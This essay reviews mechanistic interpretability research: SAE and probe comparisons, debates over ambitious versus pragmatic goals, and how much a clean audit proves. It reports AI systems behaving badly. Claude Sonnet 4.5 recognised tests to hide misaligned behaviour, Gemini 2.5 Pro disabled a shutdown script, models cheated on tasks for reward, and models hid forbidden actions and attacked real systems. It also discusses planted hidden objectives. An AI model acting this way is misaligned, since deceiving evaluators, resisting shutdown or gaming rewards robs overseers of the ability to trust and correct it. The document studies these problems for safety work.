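Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much researchers can learn from data about parts when they do not know what the parts are for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They had the complete wiring diagram, could record every transistor, and could remove any transistor and run the chip again. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

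Removing most transistors either had no effect or stopped all three games. Removing certain transistors stopped only one game, but these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program could use. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no special role in producing brightness. The wiring diagram showed repeated structures but not their function. None of these methods produced the account that a computer engineer would give, in terms of registers, adders and instructions.

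Jonas and Kording lacked good hypotheses about the levels between a transistor and a game. The chip itself was not the obstacle, since it has well-defined parts organised into levels and engineers understand it thoroughly. The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability research, where researchers in the better experiments change a specific variable and predict the new answer instead of just breaking something. Still, it shows that finding the true parts, recording all their activity and mapping every connection is not enough to understand a system if nobody knows how to group the parts.

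Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook make a related argument in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They say that dividing an AI system into separate problems and explaining each one does not reveal how the system works as a whole. They want researchers to look for its functional organisation, which is how its parts work together to produce what it can do. They also want researchers to combine many methods, as biologists do. For the chip, that would mean finding the adders and registers before explaining how it runs Donkey Kong.

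### The complexity objection

Some critics think that no amount of organisation will make a large model understandable in this way. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott set out the case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Large AI models are complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of components, and with properties that appear only at scale.
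2. Scientists seldom understand complex systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not track molecules.
3. An explanation that people can grasp must be short, perhaps a paragraph, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If such a short explanation existed, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.
4. Shortening a description removes the exceptions, and risks often arise in exceptional cases.
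5. More than a decade of mechanistic research has produced almost nothing of lasting value.

They conclude that researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that represent traits such as honesty.

The second premise is true but does not count against mechanisms in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies that lower-level mechanisms are no more real or important than higher-level ones. A meteorologist who explains a storm by warm air rising, cooling and shedding its water is describing a mechanism with large parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own approach and research with SAEs both involve studying patterns across neurons. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether tracing how such patterns produce one another is worthwhile.

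Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the general claim that complex models cannot be interpreted. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Jonas and Kording's methods failed on the microprocessor, which is also closed, deterministic and built by people, and this weakens his reply. But Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough and takes the objection as a reason to find better ones. An understandable account of the microprocessor does exist, which supports his position.

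The third premise is right about the adding network, which has more than 200,000 weights but can be explained in a few paragraphs and replaced by a one-line program. No paragraph will explain a leading language model. But people don't need to hold an entire explanation in mind at once. A physiology textbook is too long for that, yet readers can use its chapter on the kidney because the kidney depends on the rest of the body in a limited number of ways. So the premise rules out a short explanation of everything in a model. It rules out a long, well-organised one only if models are not nearly decomposable, which is the point in dispute.

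The fifth premise was already too strong for small networks, and newer work on large ones has weakened it further. For example, researchers used natural language autoencoders to trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data.

The fourth premise is the most serious. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* agrees that complexity is the main obstacle and expects progress to come from laws about coarse, average properties of networks. The history of physics makes that plausible, but a law that is accurate on average could miss the one unusual prompt that makes a model behave dangerously.

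### Knowing which details to ignore

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) aim to make coarse descriptions safe by borrowing from renormalisation, a family of methods in which physicists average over the fine details of a system, adjust the description so that it still gives the right large-scale predictions, and repeat. At each step, some quantities become more important and others less so, which is why a theory of water waves can leave out molecules.

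A similar method for networks would identify which features matter at a given level of detail and bound how much the discarded ones could change the result. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to the way one element for scientists splits into elements for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as an SAE grows. The splitting would then be a change of resolution, and it would be useful to ask whether the model's behaviour depends on the finer distinction.

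The proposal addresses the right problem, but it is still a research plan. Physicists have an obvious scale, such as distance or energy. Language models have several candidates, including the length of text a feature depends on, and nobody knows which is best or whether one will be enough. The limits on discarded details also have to hold for rare inputs, and Gross and colleagues found such limits hard to obtain even for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

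### What a million correct labels would leave out

Even a million labels that each correctly stated what activates a feature of a language model could leave out much of how the model works. In the adding network, for example, each neuron could have a correct label giving the frequency and angle to which it responds. If someone then shuffled the neurons' output weights, every label would remain true, but the network could no longer add. It adds because each neuron's output angle is about twice its input angle, and because the angles are spread around the circle. Labels that also described outputs would capture the doubling, but no single label could capture the spread, because it depends on all the neurons together.

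In a language model, the missing facts would be mostly about how features interact. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair every second would take roughly 16,000 years. Some pairs may interact only when a third feature is active. Suppose a model has accurately labelled features for a question about medication, for signs that the user is distressed, and for refusal. Someone who knew only these labels could not tell whether the model would refuse when a distressed user asks about a dose, because that depends on the strengths of the connections and on whatever else is active. Nor could they tell what else would change if developers weakened the connection to refusal. They would therefore fail both the what-if test and the repair test. Hilton's very low estimate of how much researchers understand reflects this gap.

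AI systems could check far more interactions than people can. If one of them traced all the important connections and correctly answered any question about what the model would do, its users could predict and perhaps repair the model. It is less clear whether they would understand it, because on de Regt's account they would also need to see for themselves, at least roughly, why the answers were right.

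## What partial understanding is good for

Nobody understands a large language model as thoroughly as the assembly premise requires, and researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some have the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering a model almost completely. Others have the pragmatic aim of answering a specific question about a model, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested, better than simpler methods can. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic work, and its page on *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200 for the ambitious aim. At least one person, Lee Sharkey, is listed under both.

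By the pragmatic standard, even a correct decomposition adds nothing to a task if someone could get the same answer by asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a small classifier.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then tried them on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. In the results it published in March 2025, a linear probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on attempts to get around safety training that looked unlike its training examples. A single SAE element could not even fit the training examples. About 20 elements together could, and they also did well on new requests of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a classifier made of a few readable elements to handle unfamiliar requests better than an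 ordinary probe would.

Reconstruction error seems to be part of the reason. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation itself, that probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some information about harmful intent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) adds that SAEs gave similarly poor results in unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge).

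Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would suit SAEs better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they collected 113 classification datasets and made the task harder in four ways: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with so many datasets, any reasonable method will win a few by luck. The researchers therefore compared choosing from both SAE probes and ordinary methods with choosing from ordinary methods alone, and found no consistent gain from adding SAE probes.

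*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, covers both steering and detection in Google's Gemma 2 models. To do well at steering, a method must bring a concept into the model's answers while the model still follows the user's instruction and writes fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and SAE elements scored 0.17. For detection, the researchers measured how often a method gives a passage with the concept a higher score than a passage without it. SAE elements did so about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A far simpler method reached 94 per cent. It subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, then measures how far a new activation points along the resulting direction. *Methodological disaster zone* discusses this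 result alongside the broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

The choice of elements explains some of the steering result. When Dana Arad and colleagues later discarded elements with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. But even a threefold increase in the *AxBench* average would leave SAEs well behind prompting.

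In Part 2 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open models instead of a trained dictionary. They selected the neurons by reading the passages that activate each one, its automated description and the words its output promotes. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. This is a respectable result because a neuron needs no further training and no labels, so someone could have a rough detector for a new kind of harmful text the same day they think of it.

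Probes have become the practical choice for detecting problems that people can already describe. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first screen against attempts to get around safety training. Probes cost orders of magnitude less to run than language models doing the same job. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a high score, while the model is still working. These probes don't require a list of the model's other features.

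The comparisons are biased, however, because somebody had already named the concept in all of them, and the winning methods could usually learn from examples of it or had a prompt that mentioned it. A probe is good at spotting harmful requests partly because it was trained on thousands of them, and nobody can collect examples of a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for something nobody has named

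Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever reward models would rate highly, even if users would dislike it. The training included documents about fictional errors attributed to reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three found the objective using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team failed to find it, but could only exchange messages with the model.

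An SAE suits such a search because nobody has to guess the explanation first. But the three successful teams also had the model's training data, so the exercise does not show how much the SAE contributed on its own. Amodei reports only that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. When AI agents later investigated a similar model, an SAE did not reliably help them, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders did.

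Two students supervised by the DeepMind team made a discovery of this kind by accident. While using SAEs to study why models invent facts, they found elements that seemed to be active on a person or thing only if the model had learned something about it. Steering with these elements made a model answer when it would otherwise have replied that it didn't know, or give that reply to simple questions. Nobody had set out to detect this property, so there would have been no labelled dataset for it. In line with the comparisons above, Google DeepMind concludes that SAEs are powerful for finding unexpected things, but that a researcher with a clear target does better to build a dataset.

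Shone and Dunlap give an example where behaviour alone would have misled people. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then check that it fails an exam on it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks. With most of the methods they tested, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than gone, and examining neurons helped to show how it was hidden. A model could get a low exam score either way, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release the weights, because other people might undo the hiding.

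### From Amodei's race to DeepMind's turn

Amodei's 2025 essay describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. But he thought systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

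His main reason for urgency is that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of its intentions, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He also thinks opacity keeps the debate about AI risk polarised. Without a way to catch a model planning a deception, people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable.

Potts agreed that interpretability could help with safety in the long run, but wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would put most of his near-term effort into adversarial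 testing and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when behavioural tests begin to fail.

Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them.

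The experiment showed that the score of 0 was misleading. The 8 per cent is harder to interpret, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness and may have had side effects. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the result also depended on the choice of vector. Hewitt (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained one steering vector that pushes a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He built these vectors deliberately, and ordinary ones may not behave this way, but they show that a researcher who has tested a vector at one strength cannot assume it will mean the same thing at another.

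For DeepMind's team, the Sonnet case was a model for how to work. The team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, and gave several reasons:

- Models now do things worth investigating, such as scheming or cheating on their tasks, that earlier models didn't do.
- Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere.
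- Known obstacles remain, including reconstruction error, self-repair and the cost of training models that are simple from the start.
- Models increasingly write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, which makes the algorithm as a whole far more complicated than the calculation of one token.

Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In its own statement, the team is more cautious, calling ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and asking only that researchers judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

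This demand came from its experience with SAEs. In 2024 the team improved its dictionaries by the usual measures, lowering reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but it could not tell how much a given error would matter to anyone using them. It learned much more from tasks with a clear outcome, and now recommends starting any project with the methods that need the fewest resources.

Researchers did not need to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to investigate why it sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished. Disabling the script looked like self-protection, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two incompatible instructions. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority over the maths, the model always complied.

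### The case for still trying to understand everything

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because few people remember the open-ended programmes that led nowhere. But the first commenter is right that a field that funds only work with foreseeable benefits will miss some of the largest benefits.

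*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that researchers judge methods that look inside a model against prompting on the same tasks, even though these methods have drawbacks that prompting does not. Researchers then keep the methods that beat prompting, whether or not they produce understanding. DeepMind's proposal partly addresses this by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as finding a planted goal or predicting the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from deceiving. But each task must have an answer that someone can check, which favours faults that researchers already know how to create.

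Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after DeepMind's announcement. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the programmer may piece it together into a false picture. A proper debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong, including ones the programmer did not know they were making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would likewise help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He also argues that future models may differ greatly from present ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

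Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can measure whether circuits are becoming smaller while still accounting for the model's behaviour. His group's bracket-counting circuit is a good example, since it led to a correct prediction of an error nobody had yet observed. His argument about future models is harder to assess. A method nobody understands may fail without warning, but an explanation of a small sparse model may not carry over to a large one, and nobody in the ambitious programme has yet explained a large model well enough to find out. Cammarata and others who think neurons are readable have since given the ambitious side new hope, although their evidence mostly concerns single neurons.

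### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main focus had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

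Lindsey's argument rests less than DeepMind's on disappointment with decomposition and more on present needs. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which part of the context prompted its behavior. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

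The comparisons from 2025 may underestimate how useful internal methods will be. The shutdown investigation was easy because the source of the confusion appeared in Gemini's written reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less informative, the simplest baseline, which is to read that reasoning, gets worse, and methods that use activations can outperform it without having improved. This doesn't favor full decomposition in particular, since probes and steering vectors also use activations.

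### What it means to find nothing

A partial decomposition can support the claim that something is present in a model. Suppose an auditor finds an element that is active when the model deceives people, and intervening on it changes the deception as predicted. That finding doesn't depend on interpreting the millions of other elements. An auditor who finds no such element has much weaker grounds for concluding that none exists, because it may be in the part of the model that the decomposition left out.

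An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective. Let the coverage, c, be the probability that the dictionary contains a usable element for such an objective, and suppose that the auditor notices the element 90 per cent of the time if it exists. The search then detects a real objective with probability 0.9c. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model has one anyway is

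0.1(1 − 0.9c) / [0.1(1 − 0.9c) + 0.9].

Suppose also that the search raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of models, whether or not they have a hidden objective. Because the rate is the same for both kinds of model, it doesn't affect the formula. Suppose too that follow-up experiments reduce the false alarms to 0.5 per cent and never reject a real finding. The table gives the probability of a hidden objective after each result.

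| Coverage | Nothing found | Suspicious element, before follow-up | Suspicious element that passes follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 67% | 95% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 51% | 91% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 23% | 68% |

An unsuccessful search reduces the probability from 10 per cent to about 1 when coverage is full, but barely changes it when coverage is 10 per cent. A suspicious element is also weaker evidence when coverage is low, because false alarms make up more of the findings. The auditor can run more experiments on a suspicious element, but can't do the same for an element that is missing from the dictionary.

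Nobody knows the coverage of a dictionary for a large model. It cannot be calculated from Amodei's 30 million features and billion concepts, because those are counts of different things. The share of variance explained cannot replace it either, because a hidden objective might account for very little of the variance. Coverage is also likely to be worst for the faults that worry people most. A dictionary learns common features first, and an objective that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances would rarely appear in the dictionary's training text.

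A second search tool adds little unless it misses different things from the first. If two dictionaries each have 50 per cent coverage and neither search finds anything, the second search lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5.8 to 3.3 per cent when their gaps are independent, but only to 5.3 per cent when their gaps are identical. Two SAEs of the same kind may be closer to having identical gaps, since they can share faults such as absorption even when their elements differ.

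Auditors can estimate their chance of missing a hidden objective directly, without knowing what the dictionary contains, by testing themselves on models with planted objectives. Suppose they examine 20 models, each with a different planted objective, and find all 20. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. In the example above, even at that rate, a clean audit would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 10 to about 1.5 per cent. This estimate holds only if real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. An objective that nobody planted may leave no documents in the training data for an auditor to find, so a perfect record on planted objectives could easily produce the false confidence from partial understanding that Barez and colleagues list among the field's risks.
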